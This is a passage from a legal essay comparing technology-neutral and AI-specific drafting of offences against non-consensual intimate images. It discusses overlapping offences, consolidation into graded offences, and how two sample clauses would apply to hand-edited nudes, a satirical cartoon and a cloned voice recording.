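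Vague wording can leave gaps in an offence as well as make it too broad. In McCafferty, six animal rights protesters blocked the entrance to a dairy by gluing themselves to a private road or chaining themselves to a fence. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing "a right that may be exercised or enjoyed by the public at large", which meant they did not have to prove serious harm. The UK Supreme Court held that the public had no such right over a private road. It also relied on a long-standing principle that when an offence punishable by imprisonment has two reasonable readings, courts should adopt the narrower one. Courts may therefore refuse to apply a broad phrase to the future technology its drafter meant it to cover.

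A neutral definition can be precise and still cover too much. The Law Commission's definition of an intimate image included a parent's photograph of a newborn baby, who can't consent. The Commission therefore had to recommend exceptions for family pictures of young children and for medical care, and a defence of reasonable excuse. An offence limited to AI-generated nudes would hardly need the exception for family pictures.

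Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defended technology-specific surveillance statutes in 2010 on the ground that they go out of date. If a statute lets the police intercept one kind of communication and people switch to another, the police have to ask legislators for a new power, and the legislators have to think again. This is a good argument about limits on the state, but it works badly for crimes against individuals, because the delay harms victims. Parliament's exclusion of altered images, for example, lasted from 2015 until January 2024.

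### When offences pile up

Legislators who keep adding specific offences can also create the opposite problem, in which one wrong counts as several crimes. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a gun from a state museum. American prosecutors might charge him with theft, theft of state property, theft from a museum and theft of a firearm.

Robinson and colleagues use carjacking as an example of how such laws come about. In 1992 two men forced Pam Basu out of her car while her two-year-old daughter was inside. Basu's arm caught in the seat belt, and she died after the car dragged her for almost two miles. Congress responded by making carjacking a federal crime, and states passed harsher laws of their own, although what the men did was already a serious crime. Robinson and colleagues say that legislators responding to a horrifying case tend to exaggerate the seriousness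 of the offence and have little reason to correct the sentence later. The exaggerated sentence then becomes a benchmark for the next new crime.

They do not consider whether the new name was worth having. "Carjacking" is a vivid word that people immediately understood, and it describes what happened to Basu better than "robbery" does. But newspapers were using it before Congress acted, so the public could have used it without a new federal offence.

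Robinson and Cahill call modern American legislatures "offense factories". Illinois added more than 50 offences to its criminal code in the 1980s, more than in the previous two decades combined, and over 70 in the 1990s. Theft from a library became a separate crime although the general theft offence already covered it. Robinson and Cahill explain that legislators voting on such a bill are in effect voting on whether they care about libraries. Library users would welcome the offence, and nobody would campaign against it. A bill against AI abuse has the same political advantage.

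Overlap between offences is dangerous mainly because of the power it gives prosecutors. They can threaten someone with convictions for several crimes to extract a guilty plea to one, and more than 95% of American convictions come from negotiated guilty pleas. Overlap also makes the law harder to know, for legislators as well as citizens. Someone proposing a new offence may be unable to find out how severely the code already punishes the same conduct.

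English intimate image law is heading in this direction. Once all the new provisions are in force, at least eight separate sections will contain the offences of sharing, taking, copying, creating and requesting images, sharing defaced ones, installing equipment and supplying generators. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague with semen on it and sends it to her could be guilty of creating a purported intimate image, sharing an intimate image, sharing a semen-defaced image and sending an indecent communication. The damage would probably be smaller than in America, because English judges must keep the total sentence proportionate to the offending as a whole, but his record would still list four crimes for one picture.

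The proposed remedy is to consolidate offences. An earlier version of the article, Robinson, Kussmaul and Sarahne's *How Criminal Code Drafting Form Can Restrain Prosecutorial and Legislative Excesses* (2020), would give each kind of wrong a single offence, with one subsection that defines it and another that lists the facts that make it more serious. The museum thief would commit one theft, and its grade would reflect the gun and the museum. The article reduces 11 Delaware statutes on recklessly injuring people, totalling 1,485 words, to a single offence of 172 words.

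Consolidation would suit intimate images well, and the Law Commission's tiers already came close to it. Legislators who thought that using AI made an offence worse could add it to the list of grades, but they would have to rank it beside factors such as the number of victims. They would lose the chance to announce a new crime. The grade would also have to appear on the offender's record.

### Two clauses and three cases

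The choice between neutral and AI-specific drafting is easier to judge with actual words. A simple neutral clause might read:

> A person commits an offence if, without B's consent and without reasonably believing that B consents, the person intentionally makes or shares an image that shows, or appears to show, B naked or taking part in a sexual act.

An AI-specific clause might read:

> A person commits an offence if, without B's consent and without reasonably believing that B consents, the person intentionally uses an artificial intelligence system to make an image that appears to show B naked or taking part in a sexual act, or shares an image made in that way.

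Both cover the man in the invented case, who ran his colleague's holiday photograph through an app and sent the result to three people. Three other cases are harder.

| Case | Neutral clause | AI-specific clause |
|---|---|---|
| A man makes a realistic nude of his colleague by hand in an image editor | Covered | Not covered |
| A newspaper cartoonist draws a government minister naked | Covered | Not covered |
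| A man clones his colleague's voice to make a fake recording of her having sex | Not covered | Not covered |

The hand-edited nude is the plainest failure of the AI-specific clause, because the colleague has the same complaint however he made the picture.

The neutral clause fails on the cartoon because it would criminalise ordinary political satire. The AI-specific clause avoids this only because the cartoonist worked by hand, and it would cover her if she had used an AI drawing tool. Both clauses therefore need a realism requirement, like the one in the English creation offence.

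Neither clause covers the voice recording, because both refer to images. The English offences do not cover it either, because they concern photographs and films. If the man sent the recording to someone, prosecutors might be able to charge a communications offence, but if he kept it he would probably have committed no crime. The neutral clause did not name AI, but it still applied to only one medium, so neutrality is a matter of degree and drafters can get it wrong.

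A better neutral clause would replace "an image that shows, or appears to show, B" with "anything that is, or appears to be, a photograph, film or sound recording of B", and add "however it was made". This wording would cover the hand-edited nude and the voice recording but not the cartoon. It would need the Law Commission's exceptions for baby photographs and medical care, because it would also apply to real pictures.

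The same changes would help the AI-specific clause deal with the cartoon and the recording, and it would no longer need the exception for baby photographs. But it would still not cover the man who used an image editor, and prosecutors would still have to prove that every other defendant had used AI. Ministers who want people to know that the offence covers nudification apps can say so when they announce it.
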